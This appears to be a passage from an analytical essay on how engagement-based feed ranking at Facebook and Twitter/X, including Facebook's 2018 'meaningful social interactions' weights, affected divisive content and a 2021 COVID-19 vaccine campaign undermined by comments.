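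Cunningham and colleagues collect several later findings. An internal analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on Facebook's own scoring system. In 2020 another team looked at surveys asking whether posts were good or bad for the world. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, "bad for the world" answers were more common than average and "good for the world" answers were less common. In the lists of most-viewed posts and links that Facebook published in 2021 and 2022, between 60% and 80% of the posts failed basic quality checks, for instance because the account was anonymous or the material was copied.

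The survey finding is the most relevant to public health because it covers effects beyond the reader's own enjoyment. It also concerns the extreme end of the distribution, where the selection calculation predicts the largest gap. But reach is not the same as engagement, since a post can reach millions because a large page published it. The survey also recorded users' opinions about the world, not actual harm.

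The underlying correlation between engagement and quality is difficult to measure once a feed already filters for quality. Suppose the two are unrelated, and a platform shows the 1% of posts with the highest sum of both. A post that scores low on one must then score very high on the other to be shown. The correlation among displayed posts is about −0.82, although it is zero across all candidates. An analyst who studied only displayed posts could conclude that engagement and quality are strongly opposed, when the platform's filter produced the pattern.

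Comparing feeds can also understate the harm done by optimising for engagement. Two studies found more low-quality content in chronological feeds than in ranked ones, but the ranked feeds used quality terms as well as engagement predictions, and good quality terms could hide the damage that the engagement terms do. Workshop participants knew about these problems and still felt that there was often enough evidence of a negative relationship. Their view deserves weight because they had seen data that outsiders have not, but outsiders cannot check the size of the effect from the public record.

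### An audit of Twitter's timeline

Outside researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking users about posts directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this on Twitter in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Each of the 806 American participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised timeline. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

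The chronological tweets came from accounts the users followed, so the design separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of following angry people. The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological timelines, in standard deviations. A positive number means the ranked timeline scored higher.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
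| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, from the other side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about political opponents | −0.17 |
| User wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Hostility here means animosity that a tweet's author expresses towards the opposing political side, whichever side the reader is on.

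Users liked the ranked timeline slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. As in the invented example above, the proxy worked on average but failed for one kind of content. The researchers had expected the ranked timeline to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. Instead, readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions measured.

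Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preferences are therefore also a flawed proxy, although the pool of twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, gave users few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

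The audit has other limits. Participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and they rated tweets one at a time instead of scrolling past them. The study also covered only one point in time. If authors had already learned to write angrier tweets, the chronological timeline would contain those too, and the comparison would understate the ranking's long-term effect.

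Twitter's ranking used more than engagement predictions, so the audit cannot show that those predictions caused the whole difference. A test on Bluesky, a smaller social network, helps because the researchers supplied the algorithm themselves. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that their engagement-based ranking amplified moral and emotional content and posts favouring the reader's own group.

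In an exploratory analysis of posts on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that political posts drew more engagement than non-political ones, but that hostile partisan posts drew no more than moderate political posts. Ranking may therefore mostly promote political posts, including hostile ones because they are political. But this cannot fully explain the Twitter audit, where political tweets in the ranked feed were much angrier than those in the chronological feed. Still, the finding suggests that the link between hostility and engagement varies with the sample and with how researchers define hostility.

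### X's feed and its users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger mismatch between ranking and users' values. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and measured their personal values on a standard psychological scale of 19, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each person followed and from their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm assembles. A language model trained on human ratings then labelled the values each post expressed.

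The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed, and compared those values with each user's ranking of what mattered to them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly, and −1 would mean they were reversed.

| Compared with users' stated values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.302 |
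| Values the algorithm amplified, all users | −0.150 |
| Values the algorithm amplified, Democrats | −0.229 |
| Values the algorithm amplified, Republicans | −0.041 |

People had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, but the algorithm promoted the posts that matched those values less. It amplified values such as tradition, security and following rules, and demoted caring and dependability. A replication again found a clear mismatch for Democrats (−0.199), but a slightly positive match for Republicans (0.037), so the misalignment is well supported for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

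Epstein and colleagues trace the mismatch to replies. Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on party and action. Replies matched much less well (0.056 for Republicans and −0.070 for Democrats). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If users reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm may count those replies as interest and show them more such posts, which draw further replies.

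In announcing the study, Stanford went further than the paper, stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The data on likes and reposts suggest the opposite. The problem comes from giving a heavy weight to one rare action, so the fault lies more in the value function than in engagement as a whole.

The explanation is still unproven. The researchers had value labels for only 961 engagement events, from 149 people, and only about 65 of those events (6.8%) were replies. They call for causal tests with larger samples. A person's values also differ from what that person wants to read, since someone who cares most about kindness may still want news about crime.

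After the study appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported the reply mechanism by saying that the model predicting replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a fifteenfold boost, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The study's data are from 2024, so they cannot test that claim. If Bier is right, X reduced ragebait while still ranking posts by engagement, by changing which replies counted most.

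## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

Several years earlier, Facebook had also changed which interactions counted most, on a much larger scale. In January 2018 it made "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and shares, the goal of its News Feed. Facebook chose MSI partly because its researchers believed that talking to friends was better for people than scrolling. The case therefore shows what can happen when a company chooses an engagement measure partly for its users' well-being.

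### Two reasons for the change

A month before the announcement, Ginsberg and Burke (2017), who both worked at Facebook, set out the research behind the well-being argument in *Hard Questions*. In one experiment, some University of Michigan students read Facebook for ten minutes while others posted or talked to friends on it, and the readers were in a worse mood at the end of the day. Facebook's own study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University found that people who exchanged more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness and depression, especially when they talked with close friends. Another study in the review gave a reason for caution about counting reactions, because people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

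Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. But WGBH (2018) reported that he also said time people spend interacting in the feed is "more profitable" than time they spend passively watching video.

He said less about a decline in engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years, according to internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz described the documents for The Wall Street Journal in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Staff never fully worked out why engagement fell, but they suspected that professionally made video was crowding out posts by ordinary users, and they feared that people might eventually leave. The company had long warned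 investors that lower engagement could hurt its revenue, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin point out in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

Both motives appear in one internal training video, in which an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. In 2018 both motives seemed to call for more comments and conversation, so we need not decide which was the real one.

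### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook had just over a month to decide how much each interaction should count. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 on how staff did it. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each interaction kept people posting, which was the business problem, but a comment that keeps someone posting does not necessarily make them happier.

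A like earned 1 point. A reaction, such as the "angry" or "love" emoji, earned 5, as did a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Hagey and Horwitz report that an RSVP to an event also earned 30, while Metz puts it at 15. A comment needed about five different words to count as significant. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

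The table compares two invented posts, a clinic's notice about vaccination appointments and a story about someone who died after being vaccinated. For each action, it shows the chance that a user will take it multiplied by its points, leaving out the adjustment for closeness.

| Post | Like | Reaction | Significant comment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic notice | 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | 0.002 × 30 = 0.06 | 0.19 |
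| Story of a death | 0.03 × 1 = 0.03 | 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 | 0.02 × 30 = 0.60 | 0.78 |

The story scores four times as high as the notice, although the user is more than twice as likely to like the notice. More than three quarters of the story's score comes from a 2% chance of a comment, and a comment earns 30 points whether it thanks a nurse or accuses her of lying. The closeness multipliers would not reliably correct this. Even if every interaction with the story came from strangers and every interaction with the notice counted in full, the story would still score higher, 0.23 to 0.19.

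Facebook used these points to measure whether the News Feed was succeeding. The value function that ordered posts used different but closely related weights, so the table shows what the company was trying to increase, not how it scored individual posts. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan reconstructs the ranking as a weighted sum of predicted interactions, adjusted for how close the user is to the person posting. He notes that a system trained on engagement should not need that adjustment if people simply engaged more with their friends. Facebook seems to have added it by hand to favour friends even where that reduced engagement.

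### More interaction, but no measurable gain in well-being

The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that time on the platform had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the drop in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. The two accounts may cover different periods or different kinds of time, but both report that more people used Facebook each day.

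The benefits were uneven and did not last. By April 2018 staff had found that the new metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by September Facebook was adding more video to feeds in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer made people open the app more often.

The results for users were much weaker. Facebook repeatedly surveyed people in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. Comparisons with people kept off the new ranking are better evidence, because feeds could have been getting worse for other reasons. Cunningham and colleagues report one such test, in which the new ranking raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. Another test, a survey of 100,000 people, found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group kept off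 it for six months.

That second result bears directly on Zuckerberg's stated reason for the change. If half the people surveyed were in the holdout, a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations would usually have shown up, so any average benefit or harm to the people reading the feed was probably very small. The research that Ginsberg and Burke described had found benefits from talking with close friends, but MSI also rewarded arguments between strangers, so it may have increased conversations with close friends too little to matter. One internal memo did find that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the extra weight on comments and reshares outweighed these gains.

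### What publishers and parties learned

Publishers noticed the new incentives within months. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. One list of things "almost all white people" were guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or quarrelling about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform", and complained that the ranking favoured "fad/junky science".

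Peretti had an interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's own analysis supported him. A researcher examined links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers in November 2018 and found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. The resulting memo concluded that the financial incentives did "not appear to be aligned with our mission".

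Political parties had similar complaints. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, which the team attributed to the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The researchers heard similar accounts from Taiwan and India.

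Outside data support only part of the Polish account. The analytics firm Sotrender studied the official pages of Poland's main parties for a Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). Negative posts became more likely to draw large numbers of shares after 2018. However, Civic Platform, a major party, had already turned more negative in 2015, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive after 2018. The data left out unofficial pages, where much of the attacking took place.

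Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined about 6.1 million Facebook posts by news organisations in six countries, including Poland, from 2020 to 2024. Negative posts drew less engagement than the rest. This makes it hard to believe that the ranking rewarded negativity everywhere. It does not refute the parties' claims, because the study covers news outlets and a later period, when Facebook had changed several of its weights.

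Confederation, a small far-right Polish party, was happy with the algorithm. It had 11 seats in parliament but more Facebook followers than any other Polish party, and its posts against lockdowns and vaccines generally did well. A video in which a doctor questioned vaccinating children drew more than 4,900 likes. The party's supporters were younger and more enthusiastic than those of most parties, which may explain much of this success. Facebook objected that engagement figures do not measure how many people saw a post.

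Complaints about who lost from the change were not always reliable. American Republicans complained to Facebook executives in June 2018, and Donald Trump's former digital strategist later said "healthy" was a cover word for reducing conservative video. But engagement with local Republican groups rose sharply after the change, even though local Democratic groups posted more often, according to research described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

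Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, used monthly Meta data on how often five political groups of users saw and shared news links between 2017 and 2019. The study estimates that the update raised homophily by 117%. Homophily here means how much more a share raises politically similar people's chance of seeing an article than dissimilar people's. Engagement also moved towards unreliable mainstream outlets and away from reliable ones. Shaw has no untreated comparison group because everyone received the update at around the same time. However, checks against engagement outside Facebook suggest that news events did not cause the shift. If the estimate is right, favouring people's closest connections had a political drawback, even though it was the part of the change with the best support in well-being research.

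### Downstream MSI

The strongest concern inside Facebook was about reshares. Researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. He warned that harmful posts could go viral before the company could catch them.

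Facebook's data scientists later focused on one term in the ranking, called downstream MSI. It raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. The post could therefore rank higher for one person because of how others were likely to react to it.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the user in the earlier example has a 2% chance of resharing the story of the death, and a reshare would lead to three significant comments further along the chain. At 30 points per comment, this adds 0.02 × 3 × 30 = 1.8 points to the story's 0.78. If the user has a 0.5% chance of resharing the clinic notice, and a reshare would lead to an average of 0.2 such comments, the notice gains only 0.03 points. The story's score rises from about four times the notice's to nearly twelve times.

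In early tests, reducing the term for civic and health posts lowered the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed it for both categories. The viewer's own predicted comments and reshares still affected ranking, and in 2021 the company was still testing other ways to rank vaccine posts. The removal also relied on software to identify a post's subject. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan, proposed a month-long test of removing the term for all posts in countries at risk of violence, because the software missed many civic posts there. Staff also thought a rule that covered every post would be easier to defend than judgements about individual ones.

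In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the removal more widely. According to her memo to colleagues, he was open to testing it but did not think Facebook could "go broad". She wrote that the company would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". That month another team proposed demoting pages that copied or manufactured viral posts. Such pages accounted for 64% of views of misinformation from pages but only 19% of all page views. TIME reports that the team deprioritised this work after hearing Zuckerberg's feedback.

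Stepanov's memo is a second-hand account of one meeting, but good evidence of Facebook's priorities. Facebook had adopted MSI as a stand-in for valuable interaction, and two years later it treated a fall in MSI as a reason to reject a change that reduced misinformation, which is close to a textbook case of Goodhart's law. It is less clear that Facebook put engagement ahead of health, since it had already accepted the change for posts it could identify as health-related.

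### Facebook's defence

Facebook maintained that the change was meant to encourage meaningful social interactions. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that it prioritised posts that inspire conversations between family and friends, and that research showed such contact was better for people's well-being than the alternative. The company also denied that the new ranking was a "sea change", since the earlier ranking had also counted likes, comments and shares, and said that it had tested several versions before the launch.

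The fullest version of the defence is *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo Facebook sent to staff in October 2021. Facebook conceded that people would see more posts from a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views, but treated this as part of ordinary life. The company argued that polarisation began rising in the United States decades before social media, and has fallen in some countries where social media is popular. Divisive posts also circulate on messaging apps that have no ranking. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook promoted anger for profit, since advertisers do not want their ads next to angry content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook employed an integrity team to limit the damage.

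These are good arguments against blaming Facebook for a country's political divisions. But Facebook's researchers had claimed only that the ranking increased the exposure of divisive and false posts, and the fact that people also argue on WhatsApp does not contradict this. Backstrom's answer also fits spammers better than it fits Peretti or the Spanish parties, who were responding to the incentives Facebook had set.

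### Cutting the weights

Facebook changed many of the weights in 2020. It had already reduced the angry reaction's weight to 1.5 points, and that autumn it cut the weight to zero. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall.

Reshares also fell to 1.5 points in 2020, but comments kept a high weight. Narayanan suspects that this rewarded posts designed to start arguments even more than before, though no published document confirms it. The example of the two vaccine posts supports his concern. Neither score in the table includes reshares, so the cut does not affect them. The story would still score 0.63 even if every reaction to it were an angry one worth nothing.

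Facebook went further with political posts in 2021, when it stopped using the likelihood that someone would comment on or share them to rank them higher. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, two other platforms said they also ranked civic and health posts differently.

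The removal was part of a wider reduction in news and politics that affected publishers far more than the 2018 change had. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) found that reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations fell by about 78% over those years, while reactions to pages such as shops and sports leagues rose. Low-quality outlets lost the most. Reactions are only an indirect measure of how many people saw the posts, but the outlets had not cut back on posting.

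In January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending the policy. The average number of reactions to a news post soon rose from 633 to 1,193, and the gains went to low- and medium-quality outlets. Donald Trump's return to office that month may explain some of the increase.

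## How Facebook's vaccine campaign was undermined on Facebook in 2021

Before COVID-19 vaccines arrived, Facebook had already reduced the role of engagement in ranking health posts by removing downstream MSI for them in spring 2020. According to a June memo, a change in health ranking, probably the same one, cut views of health misinformation in posts by between 6.7% and 9.9%. The Wall Street Journal described the memo in a September 2021 article, which Low (2021) reposted in *How Facebook's Algorithm Thwarted Its CEO's Desire To Promote Covid Vaccination*. The vaccine campaign still ran into trouble, mainly in comments, which the feed's ranking formula did not control.

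Most of the evidence comes from documents Frances Haugen leaked, and many of the originals are now public. Gizmodo published 18 of them on COVID-19 in October 2022. Harvard's FBarchive, a searchable collection of more than 800 internal documents, opened to anyone with a free account a year later, according to The Journalist's Resource. The D.C. Attorney General's Office (2024) separately subpoenaed about twenty internal studies and published redacted versions. Meta cautions that staff wrote these for colleagues who understood their limitations, and that the excerpts may lack context.

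### Warnings in February and early March

In February 2021 Facebook launched what it called the largest worldwide campaign to help health organisations promote COVID-19 vaccines (*Reaching Billions of People With COVID-19 Vaccine Information*, 2021). It also expanded the list of false vaccine claims it would remove. The new list included claims that vaccines do not work and that catching the disease is safer than vaccination.

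Facebook's software for finding vaccine misinformation searched posts but had not been built to work on comments. Research in 2018 and 2019 had already identified comments as an important source of misinformation, even under harmless articles. In an internal report in February 2021, staff admitted that they had "no idea about the scale" of the problem in comments, according to CNN's *Facebook is having a tougher time managing vaccine misinformation*.

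By the end of the month, two data scientists had improvised a way to scan comments for "vaccine hesitancy". This was Facebook's label for vaccine-sceptical content, which tends to discourage vaccination whether or not it is false. They found it twice as often in comments as in posts. In a memo of 2 March, they called Facebook's ability to detect it "bad in English, and basically non-existent elsewhere". On one sample post, the software was 20% more likely to flag pro-vaccine comments as problematic than anti-vaccine ones.

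Staff produced at least three estimates of how common discouraging comments were. The Journal reported the first and third. The second comes from an Associated Press (AP) story published by WHYY, *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users*.

| Internal estimate | Comments counted | Share that were discouraging |
|---|---|---|
| Memo from the weeks before 15 March | Comments on English-language vaccine posts | About 41% |
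| Research in February | Comments on vaccine posts | Up to 60% |
| One researcher's random sample of 110 | English comments from two weeks that mentioned both COVID-19 and vaccines | About two-thirds |

These figures can't be meaningfully averaged because staff counted different things. The sample of 110 excludes comments that don't mention vaccines, such as "Congratulations!", so its share should be higher than the 41%. That share also depends on one person's judgement and has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The 60% is an upper estimate.

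According to the memo that gave the lowest estimate, 41%, users saw comments on vaccine posts 775 million times a day. If comments in other languages were discouraging as often as those in English, and discouraging comments were seen as often as others, users saw discouraging comments about 320 million times a day.

The researcher who sampled the comments found that anti-vaccine views were 40 percentage points more common there than in a poll of Americans. Someone reading the comments could therefore have thought that opposition was far more widespread than it was. Facebook spokesman Aaron Simpson replied that the research was preliminary and overstated the amount of misleading content. His second criticism has merit, because all three estimates include worries and personal objections as well as false claims.

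### Fifty million people "one step closer"

On 15 March Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would help bring 50 million people "one step closer" to getting vaccinated (Facebook, 2021). The announcement did not define a step, which might mean finding a clinic or reading a fact sheet, so readers cannot use it to check whether the company reached its goal.

As part of the announced campaign, Facebook introduced a tool for finding vaccination sites in the United States, brought its COVID-19 Information Center to Instagram, and helped health authorities register people through WhatsApp. It was already giving free advertising to health ministries and health organisations in more than 170 countries. It also began labelling posts about vaccines. One label stated that COVID-19 vaccines go through tests for safety and effectiveness before approval.

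Some measures did affect the feed. For example, Facebook reduced the reach of posts by users who had broken its vaccine rules and of vaccine content that fact-checkers had rated as missing context. But the announcement did not mention comments, although staff had called them "a huge problem" in a presentation six days earlier. First Draft's *Vaccine misinformation in Facebook comment sections* pointed out that fact-checkers' warning labels did not apply to comments either.

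On 2 March a Facebook employee welcomed a colleague's proposal to remove all comments from vaccine posts until the software could detect the harmful ones, but managers did not take it up. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, told the AP that Facebook kept the comments because "engagement is the only thing that matters".

Facebook had other reasons to hesitate before removing every comment. Doing so would also have removed questions and messages of support. Zuckerberg had said in September 2020 that it would be hard to tell someone worried about vaccine harm that they could not express that worry at all.

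### How promoting a post could backfire

Promoting a health message on Facebook also promoted the comments underneath it. For example, UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, might use free advertising to show a vaccine post to people who did not follow its page. Some of these new viewers would oppose vaccination, and a few of them would comment constantly. Until April 2021, one person could leave up to 300 comments an hour on health authorities' posts. Other users would react to these comments, and later viewers would see them below the official advice.

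Two internal memos included a screenshot of a UNICEF post offering expert answers about vaccines. One commenter wrote that such posts made them "very wary", and the comment had 795 reactions. Facebook's researchers wrote that comments influence how much readers trust the original post, and that the risk was much higher for posts from health authorities. Vaccine comments got more views elsewhere on Facebook, but those on health authorities' vaccine posts produced a large fraction of the negative interactions.

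The ranking could have made this worse, because the order of health posts still depended partly on how likely each user was to comment. An argument under a post could therefore have helped the post reach more feeds, with the argument attached. The published findings do not measure this effect.

Wider reach increases both the good a post does and the harm its comments do. Promotion therefore backfires only if the comments do more harm than the post does good among the people it adds. In a hypothetical case, a UNICEF post persuades 20 of every 10,000 viewers to get vaccinated, while its comments dissuade 5. Showing it to 10,000 regular followers leads to a net gain of 15 vaccinations. Promoting it to another 90,000 people would add 135 more if the comments had the same effect. But if promotion attracts enough hostile comments to dissuade 25 of every 10,000 new viewers, it leads to a net loss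 of 45. There would then be 30 fewer vaccinations overall than if UNICEF had posted nothing.

A UNICEF staff member said the agency met "a huge deluge of antivax sentiment" when its posts reached a wider audience than usual, for example when they featured a famous spokesperson. It is less clear whether the hostility ever outweighed the benefit of reaching more people.

Facebook data scientists wrote in a March 2021 memo that they had heard UNICEF and the World Health Organization (WHO) "will not use the free ad spend" for vaccine posts, to avoid encouraging the commenters who swarmed their pages. The AP reported the refusal based on internal documents. Such a refusal would be strong evidence that commenters undermined the campaign, but UNICEF told The Wall Street Journal that it had kept using the advertising credits because its surveys showed that the campaigns were increasing confidence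 in vaccines.

The memo's account was second-hand, so UNICEF's own account is better evidence of what UNICEF did. The Journal did not report a similar statement from the WHO, so the claim that the WHO refused is plausible but still second-hand. If UNICEF's surveys were right, the comments reduced the benefit of its posts but did not eliminate it. The UNICEF staff member wondered how much more successful the campaigns might have been without the comments.

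### Ranking vaccine posts by trust

In March Facebook's researchers also tested ranking vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of popularity in the feeds of more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines. These users saw nearly 12% less content containing claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and 8% more content from authoritative health organisations. They also had 7% fewer negative interactions on the site.

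This experiment is the most direct evidence that Facebook's ranking worked against its vaccine goal, because the researchers changed the ranking and observed what users then saw. Facebook had already removed the downstream MSI term from its ranking of health posts, but the trust-based ranking still improved the feed, so removing that term had not solved the problem.

The 12% does not isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the researchers added a signal of trustworthiness as well as reducing the role of popularity. Like the platforms' holdouts, the test also measured only readers. The published figures have no margins of error, and with 6,000 users, a 12% change in a rare kind of content could be quite uncertain.

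Employees were enthusiastic. One wrote that they assumed Facebook hoped to launch the changes as soon as possible, and another asked whether there was any reason not to. Facebook shelved some of the suggestions and applied many of the others in April, about a month later. At the time of the test, only 10% of Americans had received a first dose, and a third were thinking of skipping vaccination.

Critics told the AP that Facebook delayed the changes to protect its profits, but the AP does not quote any document in which managers gave engagement as their reason for waiting. The company said it had needed time to consider and implement the changes. A month is not unusually long for a platform that tests each change for a week or two before releasing it, though the delay was harmful during a vaccination campaign.

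Facebook had earlier refused to remove downstream MSI more widely if doing so reduced engagement, which makes the critics' explanation believable. But worry about accusations of censorship could also have made the company slow to change how it ranked vaccine posts. In the documents that Gizmodo published, staff who advised on COVID-19 policy warned that harmful misinformation was becoming "the subject of partisan debate", and that people might criticise Facebook for demoting a false claim by a prominent politician.

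### A small number of very active accounts

Facebook also studied who was producing the vaccine-sceptical content. Dwoskin (2021) described the early results in *Massive Facebook study on users' doubt in vaccines finds a small group*, published in The Washington Post the day before Zuckerberg's announcement. Data scientists had divided Facebook's American users, groups and pages into 638 segments, and found half of all vaccine-sceptical content in 10 of them. Some of these segments overlapped with followers of QAnon, a conspiracy movement.

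In the segment with the most vaccine-sceptical content, 111 accounts were responsible for half of that content's views. They made up 0.016% of the people in the segment who wrote such content, which implies a total of about 690,000 people. Most of the top producers were individual users who posted it repeatedly. The researchers noted that users with many followers could reach as many people as a page could, without comparable scrutiny from Facebook's safety teams.

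A later analysis found a similar pattern in Facebook groups that the company had shut down for COVID-19 misinformation. About 5% of their nearly 150,000 posters wrote half of the posts, and around 1,400 users invited half of the new members. The AP presented the 111 accounts as beneficiaries of Facebook's ranking, but concentration alone cannot show that, because an account with a large following that posts all day would also get many views in a chronological feed.

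These findings became part of a public dispute. On 24 March Ahmed's organisation published *The Disinformation Dozen*, which attributed up to 73% of anti-vaccine content on Facebook to twelve people. Monika Bickert (2021), Facebook's vice president for content policy, rejected this claim in August in *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders*. She wrote that the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content, and that the 73% figure was based on only 483 items from 30 groups, some with as few as 2,500 members.

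The campaigners' percentage is a share of anti-vaccine items, while Bickert's is a share of views of all vaccine content, including official advice. This difference explains only a little of the gap between the two figures. Facebook's staff estimated that between 25% and 50% of the vaccine content people saw was vaccine-sceptical. Even at 25%, the twelve would account for no more than 0.2% of views of vaccine-sceptical content.

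Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of groups and from what each side attributed to the twelve. Bickert included posts the twelve had shared and web addresses associated with them, while the campaigners counted content that originated with the twelve, which might also include a video that a stranger had copied and posted. A researcher writing for Nieman Lab pointed out that counting misinformation posts does not show how likely users are to see them.

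Bickert's criticism of the sample is sound, and 73% is not a reliable figure for the whole of Facebook. But Facebook's own study supports the broader claim that a few accounts mattered a great deal, and her 0.05% does not refute it. However, the study's 111 accounts came from only one of its 638 segments, and the published findings do not show whether any of them belonged to the twelve. On the day of Bickert's post, Ahmed (2021), in *Fact-Checking Facebook's Latest Disinformation Campaign*, complained that Zuckerberg had just declined to tell an interviewer how many people had seen misinformation, a number that would have helped to settle the argument.

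### What Facebook changed in spring

Facebook began to deal with comments in late March, when it let users turn off comments on their public posts. By 2 April it had cut the number of comments one person could leave on health authorities' posts from 300 an hour to 13. The limit applied whatever people wrote, so it restricted the most active commenters without depending on the weak detection software. It could do little about many people leaving one hostile comment each.

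In early May, Facebook turned to measures it reserved for emergencies. Staff had argued in an internal report that the potential harm justified such measures, even at the risk of restricting too much. Reviewers could now demote posts by 50% if they were sensationalist or alarmist, or if they discouraged vaccination, even indirectly. Facebook left these posts up because they broke no rule.

A 50% demotion may not be enough when engagement scores differ widely. In the invented example of a clinic's notice and a story about a death after vaccination, the story scored 0.78 and the notice 0.19. Halving the story's score to 0.39 would still leave it about twice the notice's score.

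Facebook also lowered the ranking of comments it judged sensationalist or discouraging, and offered users prewritten vaccine facts to attach to their comments. In August, users attached these facts to about 70,000 comments, which people saw more than 10 million times. Earlier in the year, people had seen comments on vaccine posts 775 million times a day. At that rate, the comments with facts attached would make up about 0.04% of a month's views of comments on vaccine posts.

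### Facebook's replies

After President Biden said in July that misinformation on social media was "killing people", Guy Rosen, the Facebook vice president responsible for safety on the platform, defended the company's record in *Moving Past the Finger Pointing* (2021). He cited a large survey of Facebook users, run by two American universities, which found that vaccine acceptance among American users had risen from 70% in January to between 80% and 85%. Biden had missed his target of vaccinating 70% of Americans by 4 July, and Rosen wrote that Facebook was "not the reason".

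The survey is good evidence that Facebook users were becoming more willing to get vaccinated. It doesn't show what Facebook contributed, because acceptance had also risen among people off Facebook, as Rosen acknowledged. Acceptance might have risen faster with fewer hostile comments, or more slowly without the campaign.

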